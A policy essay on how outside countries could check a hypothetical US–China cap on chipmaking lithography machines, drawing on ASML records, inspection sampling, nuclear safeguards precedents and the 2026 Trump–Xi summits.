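Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Hours before the Chinese account came out, Taiwan's government said Taiwan was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

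The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and that Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". It also reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks.

The next day Chiu Chui-cheng, the head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said that an initial check had found the reports not factual and that Washington should explain. The source is *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动* (张 and 郭, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Taiwan's government had to read in a Chinese statement what the United States had supposedly said about Taiwan, and then ask whether it was true. A joint report on lithography would leave Taiwan in much the same position.

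Something similar had happened in September, when Xi visited Washington. China's account discussed Taiwan, but the American fact sheet left it out, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

This is easy to overinterpret. American officials have said for decades that they do not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing has been pushing them to go further and oppose it, and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said after the September summit that American policy had not changed, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports. Global Times has an obvious interest in making Taiwan look abandoned. Xinhua's account reports AI and Taiwan as subjects of the same meeting but does not otherwise connect them.

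Taipei has more reason to worry about weapons. According to Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026), Trump defended a pending arms sale to Taiwan by telling Xi that it was just one of many. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that the US had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales. Chang Kuo-cheng, a professor in Taipei quoted by 张 and 郭, warned that American security support could become hollow, citing delayed deliveries.

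If a lithography deal produced a year of reports showing no violations while the arms sale to Taiwan was still pending, Taiwanese officials could believe the reports and still suspect that Washington had delayed the weapons to keep Beijing in the deal. A written promise that the deal contained no concessions on Taiwan might help a little, but Taipei couldn't check for secret terms. On-time weapons deliveries would be better evidence, and Taiwan could verify them itself.

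The limit could also weaken Taiwan's case for American protection. In September a senior Taiwanese diplomat argued that arming the island serves American interests partly because it supplies the world with semiconductors, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). If the deal capped TSMC's machines in Taiwan while the company's plants in Arizona kept growing, that argument would lose force even if the United States and China complied fully with the deal.

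## What forms could an outside check take, and what would each show?

A report of no violations from Washington and Beijing could be wrong in three ways. The list of declared machines could contain a false entry, such as a machine listed as scrapped that is still printing chips. The list could also omit a machine. Or a government could conceal a violation that its inspectors found.

Outside countries wouldn't necessarily need a new IAEA to discover such things. The table compares six forms of outside check, from weakest to strongest.

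| | Finds a false entry? | Finds a machine left off the list? | Reveals a buried finding? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefings | No | No | Only if the briefer wants to | The briefing government, perhaps its rival |
| Publishing lists and findings | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Both powers |
| Makers' records | Often | If a cooperating company made it | Sometimes | The makers and their governments |
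| Observers on inspections | On visits they join | On visits they join | On visits they join | Both powers |
| Right to request an inspection | With a good tip | With a good tip | With a good tip | Both powers |
| Second inspectorate | Usually | With access beyond declared sites | Usually | Both powers and any other host |

### Telling allies, or telling everyone

American officials could brief allied governments in private. They might tell Japan about a violation that the public statement left out. But a briefing wouldn't help if the United States wanted to hide the violation from Japan too, because the officials hiding it would be giving the briefing. The United States could brief allies without China's consent unless the deal made inspection data confidential, as the INF Treaty did.

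If the governments published their declarations and findings, many more people could contradict them. A technician in Wuhan might read that a machine had been scrapped when she still worked on it every day. A satellite analyst might notice that a supposedly idle plant was still giving off heat. Neither could easily check a statement that said only that both sides had complied.

Both powers would have to agree to publication, and a full list of lithography machines would reveal trade secrets and, if it covered Taiwan, possible targets for attack. They could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each entry, a string of characters computed from the entry and a secret random number. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the machine, but if a government later changed the entry, the two would no longer match. If Beijing showed Dutch officials one entry and its random number, they could recompute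 the fingerprint and confirm that the entry was on the original list. This would stop a government from showing different lists to different countries, though the list could still be false.

### ASML's answer to an American accusation

If the United States and China published serial numbers, the Dutch government and ASML could check them against ASML's records without asking either country for permission.

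A dispute in 2026 gave some idea of how persuasive those records would be. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML's leaders whether one of their EUV machines had reached China. ASML replied with a document that it circulated among officials in Washington. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the main points:

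- There were 314 EUV machines in use around the world and 26 retired ones, none of them in China.
- ASML automatically detects when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally.
- Customers can't move a machine without ASML, because it needs special handling.

An EUV machine weighs 180 tonnes, has about 100,000 components and travels on several planes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The only one the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ever bought is still in the Netherlands. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that ASML also argues the machines need such constant servicing that nobody could run one without the company knowing.

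Senior US officials were not convinced, and said anonymously that they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related equipment to China, including gear for transporting the machines. They would not release the evidence, and they did not claim to have proof that an EUV machine was running in China. ASML denied shipping any component or equipment specially designed for EUV.

ASML probably has the better argument about complete machines. To get one to China, somebody would have had to remove it from a customer such as TSMC without the customer or ASML raising the alarm. But the officials' suspicions were partly about parts and transport equipment, and counting complete machines can't settle those suspicions. The 26 retired machines are also a weak point, because moving a machine that is already switched off wouldn't cause a lost connection, and its parts could help engineers trying to copy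 it.

ASML also had an interest in the answer, and the document was ASML's own summary. An independent auditor could examine the connection logs, visit some of the plants, find out what happened to each retired machine, and compare the total of 340 with the number of optics sets Zeiss had delivered. Without an audit, a South Korean official has to choose between an accusation with no published evidence and a denial from the company accused.

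EUV machines are probably the easiest lithography machines to monitor. NL Times (2024), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that ASML could shut them down remotely through the same channel it uses for servicing and updates. If so, ASML should be able to tell whether a machine is running. Chinese inspectors would find that data very useful for estimating TSMC's output, but they might worry that the US government could press ASML to alter it.

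### Following a DUV machine

Since China officially has no EUV machines, the count there would depend on ASML's DUV records. ASML has an estimated 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), so its sales list should cover nearly all the foreign-made ones in China. Nikon's and Canon's records would matter mainly for older types.

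China's fleet of lithography machines is large. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* reports that ASML's China manager said in 2023 that the country had about 1,400 of the company's DUV lithography and metrology machines. ASML did not give separate figures for lithography machines and metrology machines, which measure wafers instead of printing on them. It has sold many more machines in China since.

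A verifier would start by matching ASML's serial numbers against China's declaration:

- If ASML sold a machine to a Chinese plant and China didn't declare it, somebody may be hiding it. The owner may also have scrapped it or sold it abroad.
- If China declared an ASML machine that the company never sold there, it probably arrived second-hand.
- If ASML supplied an upgrade that the declaration leaves out, the machine can print more wafers than China has admitted.

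Service and spare-part records could also point to machines missing from both lists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China declares 100 machines of one type, each normally uses two of a certain part a year, and suppliers ship 260 of those parts to China in a year. That is enough for 130 machines. The plants might be stockpiling parts in case of a ban, or they might be running 30 undeclared machines. The records would give inspectors a reason to visit, but they wouldn't prove that undeclared machines exist.

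Some customers may share more detailed data. On its customer support page, ASML advertises monitoring software that finds productivity problems in chip plants. Such data could show how heavily a declared machine was used, if the plant's owner agreed to share it. However, ASML's claim that it would notice a lost connection was about EUV. If the owner of a DUV machine stopped cooperating, the company might know only where its engineers last saw it.

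Nikon and Canon should know what they sold, to whom, and what they have serviced since. I would not assume either can track an old machine in real time.

After a resale, the maker may know only the first owner. Independent repairs also make machines harder to track. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese plants have been preparing for an American servicing ban by using outside engineers and grey-market parts to rebuild older ASML machines. A rebuilt machine may contain parts from several others, so a verifier can learn less from its serial number. If the MATCH Act ended ASML's service visits, such repairs would probably become routine.

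Parts can also end up in a different company's machine. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that China's flagship home-grown DUV machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that is right, the lenses presumably came through a third party, perhaps from a dismantled ASML machine. Parts of a machine that ASML considers scrapped could therefore still be used to print chips.

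*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction. A lithography agreement could usefully apply the same rule to machines and their lenses.

A verifier would need the makers' consent to use their records, and probably the consent of the Dutch and Japanese governments. Customers might also have to agree if their contracts protect the data.

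### Machines built in China

Sales records from ASML, Nikon and Canon don't cover machines that Chinese companies build. This gap was small until recently. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China began moving its own immersion machines from prototypes towards limited commercial use.

The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took over engineering teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML installs in a typical year. The first were due to go to SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers for testing. The machines can reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. Nobody has published their speed.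 The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier machine to a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

Twenty-five slow machines would not add much to a fleet of a thousand or so. But if China left them off its declaration, ASML's records would not reveal the omission. Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan, so for a while Japanese companies' sales of those components could give a rough ceiling on how many machines it could have built. China is trying to replace those components with its own, so this evidence will probably get worse every year.

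Chinese EUV machines are further off. Researchers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen have a prototype that produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a separate 15-watt source with 90 percent domestic components, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Each layer of a chip needs a certain dose of light, so a source with a fortieth of the power would be far too slow for a commercial plant.

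ASML's EUV records should remain nearly complete for a few years. By 2030, though, Chinese plants could be running Chinese-made EUV machines, and ASML could still truthfully report that none of its own were in China.

### Sending observers

Dutch or Japanese officials could accompany American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States. If a Dutch observer saw a dozen untagged machines near Shanghai, the US government could conceal the finding only if the Dutch government also stayed quiet. Using observers from several countries with different interests would make concealment harder still.

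Observers would learn nothing about visits they didn't join. If they joined a randomly chosen fifth of all visits, and inspectors saw the machines on only one visit, the chance that an observer was there would be 20 percent. If the machines stayed in place through five visits, the chance that an observer joined at least one would rise to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). But the two governments would know where the machines were and might move them or skip the room when an observer was coming, so observers would need to choose their visits at short notice.

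They also couldn't do much if both powers had agreed not to inspect certain plants. Someone would need the right to ask for a visit.

### Asking for an inspection

Suppose Japanese officials noticed that a supposedly closed Chinese plant was buying large amounts of photoresist. If Japan had the right to request an inspection, it could ask for a team to visit the plant. The team might find a machine that was missing from every list. Makers' records can't reveal such a machine if it is Chinese-made.

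The 2025 draft treaty lets any member request a "challenge inspection", but an Executive Council has to approve it unanimously. At first the council's only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. By contrast, under the chemical weapons ban, which the drafters used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

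Once the council approves a visit, the inspected country has 24 hours to let the team in, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That would probably be quick enough for lithography, because moving a row of lithography machines in a day without anyone noticing would be very hard, whereas a smuggler could drive away with a box of chips. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

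The inspectors then report to the council. Article X of the draft does not explicitly give the country that requested the visit the right to see the result. Japan could provide the tip and hear only that the United States and China were satisfied. A better rule for outsiders would let the requesting country send an observer and read the full report.

### A second inspectorate

The strongest check would be an organisation with its own inspectors and equipment that reached independent conclusions, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina under the Quadripartite Agreement. It would need consent from the US and China, and from Taiwan or South Korea to inspect plants there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of chip plants as possible today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The inspectorate would therefore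 need seals and cameras to monitor plants between visits.

It wouldn't have to check every machine. Suppose a country declares 1,000 machines and ten of the entries are false. The inspectorate picks some entries at random, visits those machines, and compares each with the declaration. The chance that it misses all ten is roughly:

chance of missing every false entry ≈ (1 − machines rechecked ÷ 1,000)¹⁰

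If a list of 1,000 machines contains 10 false entries, an outside body that rechecks 100 machines at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it rechecks 300, the chance is about 97 percent.

| False entries | Chance of finding one with 100 rechecks | With 300 rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

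This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they see one. That is reasonable for a missing machine but less so for a hidden upgrade. If they recognised only half of the false entries they saw, 300 rechecks would give about an 80 percent chance instead of 97 percent.

The inspectors also have to choose individual machines at random, even though this means travelling to many plants. Suppose the 1,000 machines are in 50 plants with 20 in each. Visiting five plants and checking every machine there would also cover 100 machines. But a cheat who knew that inspectors chose whole plants would put all ten false entries in one plant, and the inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of picking it.

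### What no sample of the list can find

All 1,000 entries could be true and the country could still have ten more machines that it never declared. The inspectorate could then recheck the entire list and find nothing wrong, because it can only pick machines on the list.

If the extra machines are inside a declared plant, inspectors could look for them by picking a room at random, counting every machine in it, and checking that each one is on the list. Warehouse auditors do something similar. Besides choosing items from the books and finding them on the shelves, they choose items from the shelves and look them up in the books.

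They could also check for rooms that aren't on the plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres with an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design. The practice would also suit chip plants.

Machines in an undeclared building are harder to find, and the inspectorate would have to rely on clues:

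- **Construction and heat.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends watching for new chip plants. Satellites, including infrared ones, could help, though a few machines in an ordinary factory might not stand out.
- **Purchases.** Photoresist, coating equipment and spare parts have to come from somewhere.
- **Insiders.** Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective for many kinds of AI agreement. The 2025 draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.
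- **Intelligence.** National agencies could pass on tips, and the inspectorate could ask to visit the site.

The IAEA has relied heavily on tips of this kind. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the agency's inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear sites but depended largely on what intelligence agencies chose to share to find secret ones. The older safeguards system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret facilities. Governments strengthened it considerably after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

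Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of nuclear safeguards or in the strongest US–Russian inspection arrangements. That is encouraging, but those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undetected violations wouldn't appear in the record. For lithography, the early failures are probably the better guide, since a new inspectorate would start with little experience and perhaps no right to visit undeclared sites.

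### Who inspects in the AI proposals?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements cover methods in much more detail than who would use them. Scher and Thiergart imagine international inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, even for a US–China agreement. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on detecting secret data centres, for much the same reason that makers' records are attractive for lithography.

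The 2025 draft treaty is more specific. It creates a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate monitoring, including of chip plants and EUV machines. That looks like a second inspectorate, but the United States and China would control it:

- They appoint its director-general and can dismiss him or her.
- They set its budget and pay for it.
- Either can veto its decisions.
- It must give both of them all the information it receives, without filtering.

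Other members get much less. The council can invite selected countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but it doesn't have to. It can also add members, and the drafters mention countries with particular leverage over AI development, which could include the Netherlands. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, so China could block the Dutch company ASML from selling a machine to TSMC, while the Netherlands would have no vote until it joined the council.

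The drafters chose this design because they think no agreement will work without the two powers, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They may be right, but a technical body that either power can overrule would do little to reassure Japan about a violation that both wanted to hide. The body would be more useful if its director-general could publish a finding, or disclose that a power had vetoed an inspection, without asking the council first.

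Newer work hasn't settled the question. *How to Catch a GPU* deliberately covers only technical feasibility, leaving out institutions, law and sovereignty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a more modest idea, in which accredited independent auditors confirm that chip exporters have checked who their customers are. The paper suggests that methods developed for export controls could later support international agreements.

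Such auditors could start by comparing the serial numbers in ASML's records with the US and Chinese declarations. They could publish how many didn't match without naming customers or locations. Outside countries would have to agree on who chose and paid the auditors, because a firm that depended on ASML or either government for its fees would also be accused of leniency.

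## Would Washington and Beijing accept an outside check?

As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly agreed to let anyone, including the other, inspect its chip plants. But the two have been discussing AI all year, and their officials' statements about international oversight suggest how they might respond to a proposal for such inspections.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington was slower to announce the agreement and warned that worries about access and verification could disrupt the talks.

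In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to dangerous AI incidents. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The negotiators left chip export controls out of these talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

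Both governments published the outcome of the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items under the name "AI". Neither text includes inspections, a limit on chips or machines, or a role for any other country.

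The White House did not define "incident." Neither government promised to share the warnings it received with anyone else, so if Beijing reported a serious accident through the channel, Japan might never hear of it.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to verification, but China could explain its tests to the Americans without letting them test a Chinese model.

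The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In China's account, reported by Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their overall relationship. Neither account describes a way to check the military promise. Checking it would be much harder than counting lithography machines, because an inspector would have to find out how a commander reached a decision.

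BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety. The Reuters report and the Chinese account don't mention an agreement by that name, and it may just be the military promise. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with import duties and a tariff truce still to settle.

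### "Global governance"

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded to the September agreement by warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

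Kratsios was objecting to foreigners making rules for American AI. An inspector who counted machines under a limit Washington had already accepted would not be making rules, so Kratsios could support an outside check without contradicting himself. But a permanent international inspectorate with access to Intel's plants would look a lot like what he rejected. An audit of ASML's sales records in the Netherlands would probably bother him less.

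China sounds much friendlier to international oversight, but its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organisation did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese chip plants. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and Beijing wants to host it in Shanghai. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If Beijing did give the organisation the job of inspecting its chip plants, Japan would have reason to distrust a body that China had founded, hosted and filled with its partners.

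Both governments already accept that someone should check what AI companies report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by UN advisers, lists the United States, China and the EU as places where oversight bodies audit AI safety, and adds that companies' own reports do not replace external checks. In the United States and China, though, the government decides who does the checks.

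Washington and Beijing also let the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, visit commercial chemical plants. However, the American law that put the chemical weapons ban into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Washington would probably want the same exception for chip plants, and Beijing would then demand one too. Other countries might accept these exceptions if each government had to disclose every refusal, since they could then treat frequent refusals, such as ten in a year, as a warning sign.

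An outside check also needs an agreed limit, and so far Washington has shown little interest in one. Bessent told CNBC that American AI companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. A deal that froze the number of machines in each country at today's level would preserve that lead, so Washington might come to like it and Beijing would probably refuse. Beijing might prefer equal limits, but Washington would probably reject them because they would let China catch up.

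### What researchers from both countries propose

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's promises about advanced AI. It draws on past cooperation to examine what Washington and Beijing could realistically do together, and discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. For example, "China will limit its chipmaking" is too vague, but an inspector could test the claim that a plant in Wuhan has no more than 40 immersion machines.

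They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They stress that some methods are less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments can accept will take more research and testing.

Their abstract describes no role for third countries, but the choice of verification method would affect what those countries could learn. A Dutch official reading a report by American inspectors who had visited a plant would have to trust the inspectors. But if a Chinese company produced a mathematical proof that its records were unaltered, the official could check the proof too, provided somebody shared it.

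In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours this kind of openness for AI models. Dong wants third parties to run safety tests, and points out that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing how the model works. The article suggests that outside verification is a respectable idea in Beijing, though one article does not show what the Chinese government thinks.

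### Who learns how the plants work?

The most obvious objection is secrecy. Each extra inspector could learn how a company arranges its machines, how fast it runs them and how many of its chips fail. Even if no inspector leaks anything, their notes and laptops are useful targets for spies.

Lawfare published an argument that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. One government would run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it had used the right program and data. In principle, a chip plant could use the same method to prove that its total exposures were below a limit without disclosing what it had made for each customer.

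This would help with usage records, but someone would still have to walk through the plant to look for hidden machines. The proof covers only the data the plant enters, so if the plant never recorded the output of three machines in a back room, the total would be wrong even though the calculation was correct.

An inspector doesn't need to know much to count machines, though. Anyone can read a serial number after a little training, and the plant could cover its control screens and the machines the agreement doesn't limit. Checking for upgrades would be harder, because an inspector would have to look inside the machine or at its settings. A few specialists could do that work while the other inspectors counted machines.

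An outside inspector would also add relatively little risk for China. Under the bilateral regime, China would already have let in the Americans, from whom it presumably has the most to hide. A Dutch inspector could follow the same route and see only the same covered machines.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that research on verification is relatively well suited to cooperation between rivals. That is encouraging for the joint design of seals and cameras. It is weaker evidence that either government would accept inspections, because researchers can work on a seal together without entering a working chip plant.

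### Inspectors who work for competitors

The people who know most about chip plants work for companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Tokyo Electron. If South Korea nominated a former Samsung engineer to inspect Micron's plant in Idaho, Micron would have good reason to object.

The simplest answer is to hire permanent inspectors who have no current ties to a chipmaker, and ban them from working for a chipmaker for some years after they leave. The inspected government could also reject individual inspectors, as Euratom and its members can with those from the IAEA. These rules would shrink the pool of experts, but equipment suppliers' engineers might be useful recruits. Chipmakers already let technicians from ASML and Tokyo Electron into their plants to install and repair equipment, even though they also visit competitors' plants.

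China has a harder problem with inspectors from supplier countries. Its plants use grey-market parts, and its best domestically made machine reportedly contains German lenses. An inspector who recognised one of these parts could help Washington find the supplier and cut it off. The Dutch, German and Japanese governments would also want to know, because somebody may have broken their export laws.

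The parties could agree that inspectors would report only the number and type of machines, and that no government would use their findings to enforce export controls. Without a rule like this, China would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from the machines that matter most, and it would probably insist on one even for the American inspectors. But a Dutch official might find it hard to ignore evidence of smuggling, and the members of Congress who support the MATCH Act would strongly oppose the rule.

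### Would Beijing see Dutch inspectors as American ones?

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have signed Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, and Japan and South Korea also host American troops. If all the outside inspectors came from these countries, Beijing could reasonably suspect that whatever they saw would reach Washington.

That fear has a well-known precedent. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN inspectorate's knowledge. Chinese officials would remember this if anyone proposed inspectors from American allies.

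One solution is for each side to nominate half of the inspecting countries. The 1953 Korean armistice set up such a commission to watch for new weapons arriving. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Korean side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members often disagreed according to which side had nominated them, and in 1956 the American-led command made the commission's inspectors leave South Korea.

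A lithography commission could avoid some of that trouble by letting each inspector publish a separate finding instead of requiring a joint one. If a Brazilian and a Dutch inspector both reported 40 machines, outsiders could be fairly confident in the number, and if the Dutch inspector reported 43 instead, they would know about the disagreement. Inspectors would also have fewer honest reasons to differ, because counting machines is more clear-cut than judging a country's intentions.

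### Losing the option to keep quiet

Washington and Beijing may worry less about protecting chipmaking secrets than about an outside body publishing a violation that both of them wanted to hide. That possibility might lead them to oppose such a body, and it is also why other countries might want one.

Their case for discretion is partly selfish, but discretion could also protect the deal. If inspectors found a dozen undeclared machines and Beijing was willing to scrap them quietly, a public accusation could make Chinese leaders refuse for fear of looking weak. The deal might then collapse over a problem the two governments could have fixed in a month.

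Delaying publication would deal with much of this. The outside body could give the two governments 90 days to correct a violation, then publish the violation and their response. They would have time to settle the matter in private, and other countries would still find out. The two governments would lose some power even so, because a violation that both refused to correct would also become public after 90 days. They might ask for a year instead, which would be much less useful to a neighbour worried about its defence.

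In return, each government's accusations would become easier to believe. NATO took nearly four and a half years to endorse the American accusation about Russia's 9M729 missile, partly because Washington was slow to share its evidence. If outside inspectors had also seen undeclared machines in China, Washington could probably persuade its allies much faster. China would gain some protection against false accusations. When American officials suspected in 2026 that EUV equipment had reached China, they released no evidence, and Beijing had no neutral inspectors to invite.

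### What outsiders can offer, and what they can do instead

To run the regime well, the United States and China would need ASML's records, production figures from Taiwan and South Korea, and Dutch and Japanese licences for new machines and spare parts. The Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could ask for an outside check in return.

Washington may think it can get what it needs without offering anything. The MATCH Act would let it impose its own export rules on Dutch and Japanese companies. That could stop ASML from selling machines to China, but it would not make China trust records that ASML handed over under American pressure. The Dutch government would have to take part willingly, and Beijing would have to believe that it was doing so, for China to trust those records.

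Countries that don't trust the regime could also hedge against a violation. The Netherlands might license exports it had been refusing. Japan might stockpile chips or build more data centres, and South Korean companies could buy extra EUV machines. The limit wouldn't cover these countries, so enough hedging could defeat its purpose even if the United States and China complied.

A simple rule shows when a check might change a government's mind. Hedging costs something whether or not there is a violation, but pays off only if there is one. So it makes sense when:

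chance of a violation > cost of hedging ÷ loss that hedging would prevent

If hedging costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, a government should hedge when it thinks the chance of a violation is above 5 percent. In the invented example of 1,000 first years, a clean report left a 6.3 percent chance of a violation when governments announced half of the violations they detected. An independent check reduced that to 3.2 percent. A Dutch official using these numbers would hedge only if there were no independent check.

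After a clean report, the Taiwanese official who started at 30 percent would still put the chance at about 20 percent without the outside check, or 11 percent with it, and would hedge either way. An outside check would therefore be most useful for governments that are unsure about the deal, because the most frightened would want other protection and those that already trusted both powers wouldn't need convincing.

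### Two parties first, with a deadline

Bringing in more countries would take time. Euratom and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement five years after the superpowers agreed on Article III, and the Trilateral Initiative ran for six years without an inspection. Meanwhile, China would be building more of its own machines, which ASML's records don't cover.

But the two powers could start without waiting for everyone else. They could begin inspecting each other while they negotiated the outside check, as Argentina and Brazil did, and promise to have it working by a particular date. It might go like this:

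1. At the start, the two governments count each other's machines. They publish digital fingerprints of their lists, inspection reports and camera footage, so that neither can alter these later without anyone noticing.
2. During the first year, independent auditors compare the lists with the records of ASML, Nikon and Canon. This requires no access to chip plants.
3. By the end of the second year, an outside body starts rechecking machines. It can also open the earlier records and compare them with the fingerprints.
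4. If the second year ends without an outside check in place, the makers' governments stop sharing records and approving upgrades until there is one.

The fourth step matters most, because temporary arrangements tend to last. The nuclear suppliers set no deadline when they accepted ABACC as a stopgap in 2011, and it was still in use 15 years later. The American offer to Euratom in March 1967 had a three-year deadline. West Germany turned the offer down, which suggests that it took the deadline seriously. Washington and Beijing might refuse for the same reason.

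But the fingerprints would not show whether a government had left a room full of machines out of its first report. An outside body that arrived in the third year might be too late to find them if somebody had already moved them.

Outside countries would want an early deadline, because their leverage over China will probably shrink. China may be making chips on its own EUV machines by about 2030. If the deal began in 2027 with a five-year deadline, the Dutch might be threatening in 2032 to withhold machines that China no longer needed. A two-year deadline would leave little time to hire and train inspectors, but the auditors could start in the first year without either government having to let any more foreigners into a plant.
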